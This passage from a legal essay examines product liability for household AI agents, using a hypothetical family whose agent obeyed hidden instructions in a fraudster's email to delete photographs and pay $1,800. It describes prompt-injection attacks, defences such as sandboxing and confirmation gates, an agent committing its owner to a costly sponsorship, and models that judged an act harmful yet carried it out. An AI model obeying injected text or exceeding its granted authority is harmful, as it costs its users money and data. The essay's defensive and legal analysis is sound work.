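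A directive also needs national legislation. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (2025), by Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues at the law firm Covington, was updated on 17 August 2026. By then, Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania had adopted laws, and eight more states, including Germany, had published bills. Hausding's *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), on the German parliament's website, announced a vote for 8 October. *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), a press release from the governing coalition, reports that the law passed that week.

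That makes at least four of the 27 member states. Others may have finished during the autumn, but many started late. In June, only about a third of member states had published drafts, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reports that the Austrian government still had no bill before parliament on 4 December.

If a country misses the deadline, a consumer there cannot sue a private company directly under the Directive. National courts must still interpret existing national law in line with the Directive as far as the wording of that law allows, and the consumer may have a claim against the state for the delay. Neither option is very attractive to a family that has lost $1,800.

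### The economic loss rule

Under US tort law, which deals with wrongful injury, people can sue over a defective product when it harms a person or damages property other than itself. A buyer whose heater burns the curtains can sue in tort for the curtains, but if the heater just stops working, the buyer's remedy is the warranty. This distinction comes from the economic loss rule, under which tort law generally does not compensate purely financial loss caused by a product.

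The leading case is *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1986 under maritime law and which many state courts follow. Turbines on several oil tankers had malfunctioned and damaged only themselves. The companies operating the ships sued for repair costs and lost income. The Court rejected their claims, mainly because a buyer can bargain over the risk that a product will not work as expected, by paying more for a better warranty or less for none.

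Courts apply the rule for a different reason when the people who lost money had no contract with the defendant. In 2019 the Supreme Court of California rejected claims by businesses that had lost customers after a huge gas leak near Los Angeles forced residents to leave. The leak had not damaged the businesses' property, and the judges saw no sensible way to limit liability if they allowed claims from everyone whose income had suffered.

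Financial loss is recoverable when it follows from covered damage. If the heater burns down a home office, the owner can usually claim the income lost while rebuilding. The rule also does not bar contract claims, fraud claims, or claims under many consumer statutes.

The rule requires judges to distinguish property from money, which is difficult with computer files. Most of the relevant cases come from other areas of law. In 2000 a federal judge in Arizona held that a power cut that wiped programming from a company's computers had caused "physical damage" under its insurance policy. Three years later a federal appeals court held, in an insurance dispute involving America Online, that data is not tangible property. In 2007 New York's highest court let a man sue for the wrongful taking of his electronic records, reasoning that they were no different from printed documents.

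The New York approach seems better for photographs. If the agent had shredded the family's album, it would clearly have damaged property, and storing the same pictures on a disk shouldn't change that.

### What the Directive covers

The European Union's Directive has a closed list of damage, and only natural persons can claim, so a company such as PocketOS could not.

- Death or personal injury. This includes damage to psychological health if a doctor recognises and certifies it, and if it affects the person's general state of health.
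- Damage to property, apart from the defective product itself and things the owner uses only for work. The €500 threshold in the 1985 directive has gone.
- Destruction or corruption of data that the owner does not use for professional purposes.

The third item is new, and the Directive's preamble gives the example of files deleted from a hard drive. The claimant can recover the cost of restoring them. If a free backup exists, there is normally no material loss to compensate.

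Property used for both work and home, such as a laptop, is covered, but data is excluded if its owner uses it for work at all. Someone in Summer Yue's position, with a personal inbox that also held a few work messages, could expect an argument over whether each batch of deleted email was professional data. If Nina Harlan had used some of the family pictures in a brochure for her business, the company would presumably argue that those pictures were professional data.

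Purely financial loss, privacy violations and discrimination do not trigger liability by themselves. The drafters distinguished destroyed data from leaked data, and left leaks to data protection law. A claimant who has suffered damage on the list can claim for all the material losses that result from it. Compensation for non-material harm, such as suffering, depends on national law.

### The Harlans' losses

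The table below adds one loss to the running case. Suppose the hidden paragraph had also included an instruction for the agent to forward Nina's mail to the fraudster.

| Loss | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Uncertain: courts disagree about whether files are property | Covered as destroyed personal data |
| Stolen $1,800 | Not covered: purely financial loss | Not covered: purely financial loss |
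| Leaked mail | Not covered: a matter for privacy and data breach law | Not covered: a matter for data protection law |
| Distress | Usually not covered without bodily injury | Covered if it amounts to a medically certified illness; otherwise only alongside covered damage, where national law allows |

The table applies only if the agent counts as a product and the family can prove a defect. It also leaves out the amount of damages, which is hard to set for the photographs because old family pictures have no market price. If a recovery firm can restore them, its bill is a clear loss, but otherwise a court has to put a figure on something that was valuable to four or five people.

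American courts have valued irreplaceable personal records before. In *Mieske v. Bartell Drug Co.* (1979), a shop lost 32 reels of a family's home movies and offered to pay for blank film. The Supreme Court of Washington upheld an award of $7,500, based on the films' value to their owners but excluding unusual sentimental value. The Mieskes did not need product liability law because they had entrusted the reels to the shop, but the method of valuation would carry over to product liability claims.

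In Europe the amount of compensation will vary by country. Under the German bill, as Freeman and colleagues describe it, general civil law governs non-material damage. That law mostly limits compensation to injuries to body, health, liberty and sexual self-determination, so a German family that could not restore its pictures might win on liability but receive very little. The Dutch draft does not expressly require medical recognition of psychological harm, which might make distress easier to claim there.

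The family probably could not recover the $1,800 under either system as a loss that followed from the covered damage to their photographs. The same email caused both losses, but the payment did not result from the deletion. A drained account also does not look much like damaged property, because the family has lost a claim against a bank or faces a higher card bill, and no object of theirs has been harmed. They have a better chance of recovering the money by disputing with the card issuer whether they authorised the payment, or by bringing a contract claim against the hosted agent's supplier, although the supplier's terms will probably limit what it owes.

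This gap covers more than fraud. People use Muse mostly for shopping, and a wrong flight, a duplicate order or an unwanted subscription costs the user money without damaging anything. So product liability, in both the US and the EU, offers the least help with the most ordinary mistakes a personal agent can make. It would help much more if an agent controlling a thermostat or an oven injured someone or damaged property.

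### India's broader idea of harm

Whether an agent is a product matters less under India's Consumer Protection Act of 2019. As Kumar, Sridhar and colleagues at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras explain in *AI and Consumer Rights in India* (2026), the Act's product liability rules cover service providers as well as manufacturers and sellers, and deficient services as well as defective goods. The paper gives the example of a coding agent that wipes a database without authorisation, and suggests treating the deletion as a deficient service or as damage to property.

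The Act also covers distress more generously, since harm includes mental agony that accompanies damage to property, even without a medical certificate. If an Indian tribunal accepted that the photographs were property, the Harlans could claim for their distress at losing them, which would be difficult in most of the United States. But the product liability rules exclude commercial and economic loss, so the stolen money would be no easier to recover than in the US or the EU, unless the family brought a separate complaint that the service was deficient.

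Only customers who had paid could make that complaint, because the Act does not count anything supplied free of charge as a service. It would protect the Harlans if they used the $20 agent, but perhaps not if they used the free one. Kumar and colleagues know of no AI-related consumer case in the Indian courts, which they attribute partly to low consumer awareness and enforcers' lack of technical expertise.

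## Design defects in software that acts for its user

Even if a court accepts that the Harlans' agent is a product and that their photographs are property, the family must show that the agent's design was defective. In most American states, that means saying what the maker should have built instead.

### The two tests

Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would reasonably expect. The test works well for simple accidents, since people know without an engineer's help that a bottle of lemonade shouldn't explode. The Harlans have a decent argument under this test, since few people expect a household assistant to pay a bill because a stranger asked it to in invisible type.

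But it is hard to say what an ordinary consumer expects of a technology that everyone knows to be imperfect, and developers can lower expectations by explaining the risks (Herbosch, *Liability for AI Agents*, 2025). News reports of agents deleting inboxes may lower them too. A notoriously unreliable agent could then pass a test that a trusted one fails, which seems perverse. California also limits the test to accidents that jurors can judge from everyday experience, and a judge there might decide that it doesn't cover prompt injection.

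Under the risk-utility test, which the 1998 Restatement adopts, the claimant has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that leaving it out made the product "not reasonably safe". Herbosch stresses that showing a reduction in risk isn't enough, because almost any product could be a little safer. The alternative may even be a product without AI, but it may not count as reasonable if it lacks the agent's advantages. The maker probably isn't liable just because Nina Harlan could have read her email herself.

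To decide what is reasonable, courts often use a formula from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour with nobody aboard. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner had a duty to take a precaution if its burden was less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the size of the loss, or B < P × L. For a design change, B includes the maker's costs and any usefulness that users lose, and P × L is the expected loss that the change would prevent. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes that courts treat an agent's safety architecture as evidence of how much care the people behind it took, which suits this comparison.

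### A worked example

In this illustrative example, a user gives an agent 2,000 tasks a year, and one task in 20,000 causes an irreversible loss of $400, such as deleting files that cost that much to replace. The user can expect one such accident every ten years, so the expected loss is $40 a year. Each task takes ten tool calls on average. A confirmation prompt takes six seconds to answer, which costs five cents if the user's time is worth $30 an hour.

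| Design | Prompts a year | Burden | Loss prevented | Does the formula require it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm irreversible acts only | 100 | $5 | $30 (75% of $40) | Yes |
| Confirm every tool call | 20,000 | $1,000 | At most $40 | No |

An agent that deletes files without asking looks defective on these numbers, and an agent that doesn't ask before every web search looks fine.

The first result depends heavily on the figure of 100 prompts. At five cents each, $30 pays for 600 prompts a year, or about one for every three tasks. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) replayed recorded agent runs to see how often various approval rules would have interrupted the user. Its main guard would have prompted the user 1,904 times in 1,209 runs that involved no attack, or about 1.6 times per run. At that rate, 2,000 tasks would produce about 3,150 prompts costing nearly $160, and the formula would no longer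 require them. Household tasks probably involve more lookups and fewer changes than benchmark tasks, but a maker's lawyer would still raise the number, and the family's expert would have to show that a designer can define "irreversible" narrowly.

The size of the loss matters as much. If the typical accident cost $4,000, the same gate would be worth $300 a year, enough to justify 6,000 prompts. But a court that applied the economic loss rule strictly might exclude a wrongly booked flight from the calculation. The 75% figure also holds only if people read the prompts, which is doubtful.

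### Least privilege and sandboxing

Under least privilege, an agent holds only the permissions that its current task requires. An agent sorting a family's mail would have no access to a payment card and no permission to delete files.

Without such limits, attackers can easily get agents to misuse their permissions. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) ran 500 crafted attacks on each of four models in two settings. On average, the attacks succeeded 90.55% of the time when the agent chose one step at a time and 79.05% when it wrote a plan first. The more capable models tended to do worse, apparently because they were better at following complicated instructions, including the attacker's. A maker therefore can't safely assume that a more capable model will fix the problem.

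*Bounded Agents* (2026) enforced permissions outside the model and tested this defence on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out everyday digital tasks while some of the data they read contains injected instructions. In a simulation where an attacker fully controlled the model, only 18 of 609 attacks (3.0%) succeeded, although a few would have failed even without a defence. The defence lowered interactive task success with Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 8.6 percentage points.

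*AGENTCAP* (2026) describes a similar system that refuses a tool call if it lacks a prerequisite, combines powers that don't belong together, or contains a protected value that nothing in the trusted context supports. On AgentDojo it cut the attack success rate from 45.63% to 5.09% with GPT-4o, and from 33.23% to zero with GPT-5.4. When there was no attack, the share of tasks the agents completed fell by 3.1 points with GPT-4o and 7.2 points with GPT-5.4. In the same comparison, Progent, a permission system from 2025, completed 68.04% of ordinary tasks, while AGENTCAP completed 78.35%. The test used a fixed set of attacks, so an attacker who studies the defence might still succeed.

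In the household above, the seven-point difference means the agent fails to finish about 144 tasks a year. If the owner spends five minutes on each, the burden is around $360, nine times the expected loss. A maker could argue from this that the law doesn't require strict permissions. The family should answer that a refusal needn't end the task. If the harness turned each refusal into a question to the owner, 144 questions would cost about $7.

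*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) describes a design that puts four separate components between an agent and the operating system, to plan, approve, execute and audit the agent's actions. On a benchmark of 313 cases, attacks succeeded 98.3% of the time when the agent acted directly and 7.7% with the full arrangement. The last part of that drop, from 30.8% to 7.7%, came from the operating system's sandbox, which confines a program to a sealed-off part of the computer. The benchmark also exposed four implementation defects that design review had missed. In a negligence case, a maker that never ran such a test could hardly claim to have taken reasonable care.

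A sandbox would have protected the Harlans' photographs if their folder was outside it, but it would not have stopped the payment, because payments go through a connection the agent is supposed to have.

The maker of a rival agent would have difficulty calling such designs impractical. OpenClaw's security guidance already recommends sandboxing and strict lists of permitted tools. OpenClaw also says its current architecture separates a trusted gateway from untrusted execution and uses rules in code to block an action whenever a check fails. This description is promotional, but it is some evidence that the design is feasible. A claimant would still want to know which protections were on by default.

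### Spending limits, confirmation and undo

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that an agent stop and ask its owner if its confidence is too low, the act is irreversible, or the cost exceeds a budget for unsupervised spending. Researchers seem to have published little on how well the budget works, perhaps because its effect is mostly arithmetic. A limit of $200 a day would have cut the Harlans' loss on the first night from $1,800 to $200. The limit has to apply to the day's total, because a fraudster could otherwise split the $1,800 into nine payments. It would also make the agent less convenient, since many ordinary Muse orders would exceed the limit and need a tap on the phone.

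A limit on a payment card doesn't stop an agent from promising its owner's money in a message. Yao recounts the case of Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed by message to a sponsorship of 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman said he couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. Yao thinks the developer or supplier could be liable for leaving out spending caps and confirmation of major commitments, and that a user who knowingly granted blanket authority would be partly to blame.

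Gates on irreversible acts also help when the agent is confused. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) reports experiments in which users falsely accused agents of mistakes, and the agents often responded by damaging correct work. One remedy was a gate in the harness that held back deletions and reversals until the agent cited evidence or the user confirmed a second time. Over-correction fell from 41.89% to 11.91% across GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3, each in four harnesses. A written rule in the agent's instructions reduced it almost as much, to 13.15%. But a written rule can be lost when the harness compresses the agent's text, as happened to Summer Yue.

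The choice of which actions need the user's approval strongly affects how many harmful ones are paused. In *Can You Undo It?*, the guard would have paused all 29 harmful actions that the researchers could attribute to attacks. A cruder rule that separated reading from writing would have paused only 18, with nearly as many prompts (1,895 against 1,904). The replay counted only pauses, so it can't show whether a user would have refused the actions.

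Some makers would rather have software approve an agent's actions. *"Shall We Approve?"* (2026) tested automatic approvers on coding agents. One of them, TS-Guard, blocked at least one command in 86.8% of the tasks in one benchmark. It blocked the command that did the damage in only 8.8% of the dangerous tasks, and it blocked harmless counterparts of those tasks equally often. Another, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, blocked the damaging command in 14.7% of the dangerous tasks and blocked 15.7% of the harmless counterparts. Approvers like these interrupt the work without telling dangerous commands from safe ones.

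*SEAM* (2026) is more encouraging about a check by the agent's own model. It showed models the screen at the moment before a harmful act and asked whether to stop or proceed. GLM-5.3-Flash answered "stop" on 405 of 450 harmful tasks, but went ahead with 164 of those 405 in its actual runs. Across the five models and settings, the share of "stop" answers that the model had contradicted in its runs ranged from 16% to 68%. A harness could ask the question separately and enforce the answer, which seems an easy design change. The counts cover only harmful tasks, so they don't show how many harmless ones the check would also halt.

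Undo lets the mistake happen and then reverses it. *"Shall We Approve?"* also tested YoloFS, which had no approver but let the agent reverse its changes. The agent reverted something in 66 of 102 dangerous runs, and only 3 of those runs ended in harm, compared with 33 of the 36 runs without a revert. The comparison isn't a clean experiment, since the agents may have reverted in the cases where the damage was easiest to notice.

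The family's best argument about the photographs is probably that the deletion should have been reversible. Desktop computers have had recycle bins for decades, and keeping deleted files for 30 days takes a little disk space and requires no prompts. A command issued by a program can bypass the bin, so the harness would have to keep its own copy. Payments are harder to reverse, but a harness can delay them. A rule that holds any payment to a new payee until morning would have given Nina Harlan a chance to notice $1,800 going to a company she had never heard of.

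### Separating trusted from untrusted text

These measures limit the damage after a model has obeyed the wrong text. The more direct remedy is to stop it from obeying that text. Developers can train a model to give more weight to text that carries a particular marker, as Syed and colleagues describe, but this makes the error less likely and does not rule it out.

In 2025, researchers at Google and ETH Zurich built a stricter system called CaMeL. One model sees only the owner's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model reads emails and web pages but can't use tools. The harness records where each piece of data came from and blocks a tool call if a protected input came from an untrusted source. CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system.

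Under such a system, the Harlans' agent could not have deleted the folder, because the owner had never asked it to. Preventing the payment is harder, because households also receive genuine bills by email, and the amount and account number on an electricity bill are as untrusted as those in the fraudster's message. A harness that refused to pay either would annoy people. It could instead check the account number against past payments and ask the owner about anything new.

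### The European test

Claimants under the European Union's Directive don't have to propose an alternative design, since the test is the safety that people may expect or the law requires. Several of the circumstances that a court must weigh suit agents well:

- how people can reasonably be expected to use the product;
- its ability to go on learning or acquire new features, which would include skills;
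- the foreseeable effect of other products that people use with it, such as a mail service or a payment app;
- the moment when it left the manufacturer's control;
- safety rules that apply to it, including those on cybersecurity;
- any recall or other safety intervention.

The standard is what the public at large may expect, so the Harlans' own optimism or caution is irrelevant. The preamble adds that warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe, which removes much of the American maker's opportunity to lower expectations. It also states that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. That description closely fits an agent, though the preamble doesn't use the word.

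Evidence about alternative designs would still help, because a judge deciding what the public may expect would surely want to know that a recycle bin costs almost nothing to add. The manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under its control. Prompt injection is so well known that this defence would fail for the Harlans' email, though it might work for a new kind of failure.

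German courts may be among the first to apply these criteria to an agent, since the country's new law takes effect on 9 December, according to *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026).

### Failures that occur only sometimes

The maker will reply that the same agent had processed thousands of emails without trouble. Herbosch partly accepts this, noting that an occasional wrong output doesn't make a system defective and that the claimant must show that a defect caused the damage.

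The family should therefore base its claim on the missing safeguard. A car without seat belts is defective even on trips that end safely. Similarly, every copy of the software lacks a confirmation gate every night, though the model may make its mistake on only one night in a thousand.

Causation is harder to establish, because an American claimant must prove that the missing safeguard would more likely than not have prevented the loss. In the worked example the gate prevents 75% of losses, so the claimant passes. If a safeguard prevented only 40%, every claim would fail, even if the safeguard were free and the maker had been foolish to omit it. Herbosch suggests borrowing the "loss of chance" rule from medical malpractice, under which a patient whose doctor's error removed a 40% chance of recovery can claim 40% of the loss. Courts have mostly limited that rule to medical cases.

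One advantage of software over heaters and cars is that an expert can give the same email to the same version of the agent a thousand times, with and without the gate, and report how often it sends the money. Few accident cases have evidence that good, but the test is possible only if that version still exists.

### When the model changes

AI companies replace their models every few months, and a hosted agent's behavior can change overnight without any action by its owner. US product liability normally requires that the defect existed when the maker handed the product over. A maker hands over a heater once, but a court could reasonably treat each update to a hosted agent as a new delivery. The claimant would then have to show which version was running when the harm occurred.

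If the company adds a confirmation gate a week after the Harlans complain, federal courts generally won't let the family use the change as proof that the earlier design was defective. If the company denies that a gate was feasible, the family can use the change to show that it was. Lawmakers adopted this rule so that companies would not be afraid to fix their products.

The Directive similarly doesn't treat an older version as defective merely because a better one is released later. But it is much more generous to claimants on the timing of defects. A manufacturer that can still send updates retains control of the product, so it can't avoid liability by proving that the fault arose after the sale if the fault came from its software, an update, or its failure to supply an update needed for safety. These rules would cover a regression in a new model and a known weakness to prompt injection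 that the company had left unpatched. The Directive's preamble gives the example of a television sold as including a video app that the buyer must download from a third party's website. The television's maker is liable for the app's defects alongside the app's maker. A company that advertises an agent together with its catalogue of skills is in a similar position.

### Proof without the logs

To show that the deletion followed the email and that nobody had approved it, the Harlans need the record of tool calls. With the hosted agent, this record is on the company's servers. An American court can order the company to produce it, but only once the family has sued and survived a motion to dismiss, by which time their legal fees would far exceed $1,800. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes more generally that harm is difficult to trace to particular design choices when companies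 don't publish full information about how they manage risk.

American law gives some help to claimants who lack direct evidence. The Restatement allows a court to infer a defect from an accident of a kind that ordinarily results from one, though the inference is harder to draw when a fraudster's email contributed to the accident. In California, once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the maker has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Yao would go further and require whoever controls the logging to keep tamper-evident records of prompts, tool calls, approvals and permissions. If the records are missing or selective, the court could assume that the missing evidence would have counted against that party, or shift the burden of proof to it.

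Under the Directive, a claimant who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can get a court order requiring the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets and require the defendant to present technical material in an understandable form. Claimants must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but courts must presume some of these in certain situations.

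- They presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose evidence as ordered, if the product breaches a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in foreseeable use.
- They presume causation if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind that typically follows from that defect.
- They presume either or both if the claimant faces excessive difficulty of proof, especially because of technical complexity, and shows that the defect or the causal link is likely.

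The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. The preamble's example of an obvious malfunction is an exploding glass bottle. A company would object that the Harlans' agent had followed exactly the instructions it read, and that a criminal had written them.

Missing logs are a gap in this scheme, because the duty to disclose covers evidence that the defendant has, and a company may not breach it by never keeping a log. The preamble treats a product as breaching the safety rules if it lacks logging that the law requires. But the EU's AI Act requires logging for systems it classes as high-risk, and a household assistant probably isn't one. The family would then depend on the presumption for excessive difficulty, which fits them fairly well. The preamble lists machine learning among the signs of complexity and says that a claimant need not explain how the AI system works. The email, the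 empty folder and the time of deletion should be enough to show that a defect is likely.

The free agent's logs are instead on the Harlans' own laptop, so a defendant can ask the court to order the family to produce them. The logs would include the evening when Nina chose "always allow".

These presumptions apply only to product liability. The European Commission proposed a separate law to make causation easier to prove in fault-based claims, but later withdrew it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that members of the European Parliament were divided in October over whether to bring such rules back.

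### Bad training data as a manufacturing defect

Design defect claims are hard because the claimant has to argue about reasonableness, whereas liability for manufacturing defects is still truly strict and requires no proof of fault. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that strict liability remains a viable option for harm caused by AI systems.

Herbosch, who teaches law and AI at KU Leuven in Belgium, proposes treating some AI failures as manufacturing defects, which are judged more strictly than design defects. The argument depends on how the product is defined. On a broad view, the design of an AI system includes the algorithm, the training process and the resulting model, so poor training data is part of a poor design. On a narrow view, the product is only the finished set of parameters that turns inputs into outputs. Training data is then more like a material used in production, such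 as the steel in a car. A bad batch of steel is a manufacturing defect, so a bad batch of data could be one too.

The case for the narrow view is economic. Herbosch argues in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (2025) that developers choose the data, can correct it most cheaply, and can spread the cost through their prices. Under a reasonableness test, they don't pay for all the harm they could prevent, so they invest too little in prevention.

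Herbosch concedes that no established case law supports the proposal, that bad data is only one source of wrong outputs, and that the better view may depend on who trained the system. A heater with a loose wire is easy to recognise by comparing it with others in its batch, but every copy of a model has learned from the same data, so a court would need some account of the data the developer meant to use. The claimant would also have to connect a particular tool call to particular flaws in an enormous body of text, which is much harder than running the agent with and without a gate.

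The proposal would do little for the Harlans. Their agent obeyed a stranger because it couldn't reliably tell who had written the text it was reading, and no known method of cleaning the training data fixes that. Herbosch's analysis excludes vulnerabilities that expose agents to hacking. The proposal would be more useful to someone whose agent had learned from sloppy examples that "tidy up" means "delete". The question hardly arises in Europe, which has a single test for defects.

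### A fixed object and a sequence of acts

A more basic objection is that product law is made for objects a judge can examine, such as heaters, while an agent's harm lies in a series of steps that nobody wrote in advance and that may each look harmless. Osmond, of Queen Mary University of London, argues in *Liability Frameworks for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) that existing product liability cannot adequately address misread instructions, prompt injection and cascading failures, all of which a safety audit found in OpenClaw. Osmond wants the law to govern the agent's whole sequence of actions, with compulsory logging and auditing, strict liability for a class of highly capable agents, and financial reserves modelled on those that banks must hold.

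This objection has some merit. Syed and colleagues list compounding errors over many steps among the features that distinguish agents from earlier systems. If each step goes wrong one time in a thousand, a fifty-step task goes wrong about one time in twenty, even though a test of any single step would look reassuring. The objection is also strong where damage accumulates, since forty small purchases, each of them sensible, can empty an account.

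But product law has always considered how products behave in use, such as how a car handles a skid or how a drug acts over ten years. Although an agent's steps vary, the program that decides which steps need approval stays the same from task to task until somebody updates it. Most of the remedies that the objection seems to call for, such as a running total on spending, are features of that program, so a claimant can offer them as alternative designs. Herbosch reaches a similar conclusion by another route, arguing that today's agents are enough like traditional products for existing law to work with adjustments.

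Yao accepts that the harm lies in the sequence and uses the log to divide it up. A court would classify the harmful step, and not the incident as a whole, by looking for four things in the record:

1. whether the user had set an overall goal;
2. whether a chain of subgoals or tool calls connects that goal to the harmful step;
3. whether the step fell within the agent's declared scope and the permissions the user had granted;
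4. whether it crossed a high-risk boundary, for instance by being irreversible or affecting a third party, without confirmation.

The Davos sponsorship was connected to what Heyneman wanted, so Yao would examine who controlled the means and whether the interface gave Heyneman a real chance to refuse. If nothing connects an agent's step to the user's goal, the user is not liable, and the developer faces strict product liability for a design that allowed the agent to drift.

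This sorting is difficult in the Harlans' case. Nina had asked the agent to deal with the inbox, and paying a bill that arrives there is arguably part of that. Deleting a folder of photographs is much harder to connect to her request. A court could therefore place two tool calls, made seconds apart in response to the same email, in different categories. But both calls were irreversible and neither had a fresh confirmation, so under Yao's standard the missing confirmation step counts against the developer in either category, though Nina's "always allow" may weaken the case against it.

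## Warnings, permission prompts and consent

The maker of the Harlans' agent will rely heavily on two parts of the setup process, a note that messages from strangers might mislead the agent and the permission prompts at which Nina chose "always allow". If the note was an adequate warning, the family loses its failure-to-warn claim. If it wasn't, the agent may be defective even if its design was reasonable.

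### What the claimant has to prove

A claimant who alleges failure to warn must show that the maker knew or should have known of a risk, that it gave no warning or an inadequate one, and that a proper warning would have prevented the harm.

Sellers' knowledge of the risk is the easy part to prove. OpenClaw explains in its published security guide that injected content from one sender can cause actions that affect devices and shared data, and a company selling a rival agent could hardly claim not to know this.

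An adequate warning has to catch the user's attention and convey how serious the harm could be and how to avoid it. Nina's note didn't mention money or files. It could just as easily have read, "An email from a stranger can make this agent spend your money or delete your files without asking you."

The third element is harder for the family. Many states presume that a user would have read and followed an adequate warning unless the maker proves otherwise. Other states require the claimant to prove this. Nina doesn't remember the note, so the maker would argue that she would have clicked past a better one too. In many states, a claimant who never read a warning can't challenge its wording but can still argue that the maker put it where people don't look.

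### Obvious dangers, and dangers the maker could remove

Nobody has to warn that a knife cuts, because people already know it, and warnings about obvious dangers make them less likely to read the warnings that matter. But it is hard to decide how much of a danger is obvious. Everyone knows that coffee is hot, but in 1994 a New Mexico jury found for a woman who had spilled McDonald's coffee in her lap, although the cup carried a caution. Few customers knew that coffee at that temperature could cause third-degree burns within seconds.

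Most users probably know that an agent may book the wrong flight, and a court might hold that the maker doesn't have to warn them. It is much less obvious that an agent can take instructions from an email, even from text the user can't see. This could change, since each news story about a hijacked agent makes it a little harder to argue that the public doesn't know about the risk.

A warning also doesn't excuse a danger that the maker could reasonably have designed out. The American Law Institute's 1965 Restatement let sellers assume that people would read and follow their warnings. The 1998 version requires the safer design if a warning would leave a significant part of the risk in place. That year the Supreme Court of Texas applied this rule in *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire v. Martinez*. Roberto Martinez had tried to fit a 16-inch tyre to a slightly larger wheel, and the tyre exploded. Its label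 warned against doing this and showed a worker being thrown into the air. The court upheld the verdict against the manufacturer because a stronger tyre edge, which competitors already used, would have prevented the explosion.

So even a perfect warning about deleted files may not save a maker who could have kept a copy of them for 30 days.

### The warnings that agents carry

OpenClaw's documentation is fairly candid. The May 2026 version of its security guide calls the software "both a product and an experiment" and adds, "There is no 'perfectly secure' setup." The guide also includes a strict configuration that blocks commands and file access, and it advises starting with the smallest access that works.

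The defaults are much looser. According to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, the agent can run commands on the owner's computer without asking for approval unless the owner changes the settings. The security guide calls this "intentional UX", a deliberate choice about the user's experience. With the default settings, a command deleting the Harlans' photographs could run without a prompt.

OpenClaw's *Security*, the November landing page, describes the defaults as conservative and assures readers, "Run on those defaults and you are in good shape". The passage is mainly about who can connect to the agent or send it messages, where the defaults are cautious, but a newcomer would probably take it to cover everything. American courts have held, mostly in cases about prescription drugs, that enthusiastic promotion can cancel out a printed warning, and a claimant could make the same argument about this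 page.

Terms of service are a poor place for a warning, since companies write them mainly to allocate risk and few customers read them. Under the December 2024 version of OpenAI's general terms, customers had to "evaluate Output for accuracy and appropriateness" before using or sharing it. A customer can do that with a draft email but not with a bill the agent has already paid. American courts generally refuse to apply the liability limits in such terms to bodily injury from a defective product, but they are more willing to apply them to property damage, which is the Harlans' problem. The EU Directive doesn't let a manufacturer contract out of liability to the injured person.

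Permission prompts come closest to the moment of danger, and a good one can identify the payee and the amount before a payment is made. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) compared 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents. According to a summary by Salerno, Gao and colleagues in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), it found that commercial systems often make users choose between tiresome manual approvals and automatic decisions by a model, with little transparency.

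The scope of "always allow" also varies. In OpenClaw, it now usually approves one exact command in one folder, but for some add-on tools it approves the tool with any inputs. For a payment tool, that would mean any payee and any amount. If Nina's screen didn't make that clear, her failure-to-warn claim about the "always allow" button is stronger than her claim about the note on strangers.

### The hobbyist disclaimer

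Peter Steinberger told CNBC that OpenClaw was a hobbyist project and not meant for nontechnical users, according to SlashGear's *The Hottest New AI Agent Is Here*. The interview is a poor warning because people don't see it when they install the program.

The statement about the intended audience would carry some weight if that audience had stayed small, because a maker who sells only to specialists can often assume that they know the usual dangers of their trade. But TechCentral.ie's *OpenClaw creator announces move to OpenAI* (2026) reports an estimated 2.3 million downloads in a single month. *Who is OpenClaw for?*, a blog post by a user, describes a one-line installation command and a guided setup that "holds your hand", followed by maintenance that requires the skills of a server administrator. Its author concludes that the project is aimed at nontechnical people but needs a technical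 person to run it properly.

A maker has to warn the users it should expect, and by February 2026 Steinberger could see who those users were. Once they make up a large part of the market, the disclaimer may even hurt the maker, because it shows that the maker knew the software was unsafe for them. The disclaimer would help only if the installer displayed it prominently and the setup then kept dangerous abilities switched off for anyone who was unsure.

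Companies selling to households can't use this defence. Steinberger himself has since joined OpenAI, where he aims to build an agent that "even my mum can use", according to Build to Launch's *OpenClaw Review*.

### Whether people read the prompts

Few users seem to notice initial security warnings. In *Are You Sure?* (2026), a study of how agents can deceive their users, only 24% of participants noticed the initial security disclaimer, while 97% trusted agents to perform tasks correctly.

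Prompts during a task seem to do somewhat better, though the evidence is self-reported. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had grown less careful over time. Respondents reported taking more care with requests to write or delete. Most (58.9%) said they would never give an agent access to their email or other personal information, which a personal agent needs from the start.

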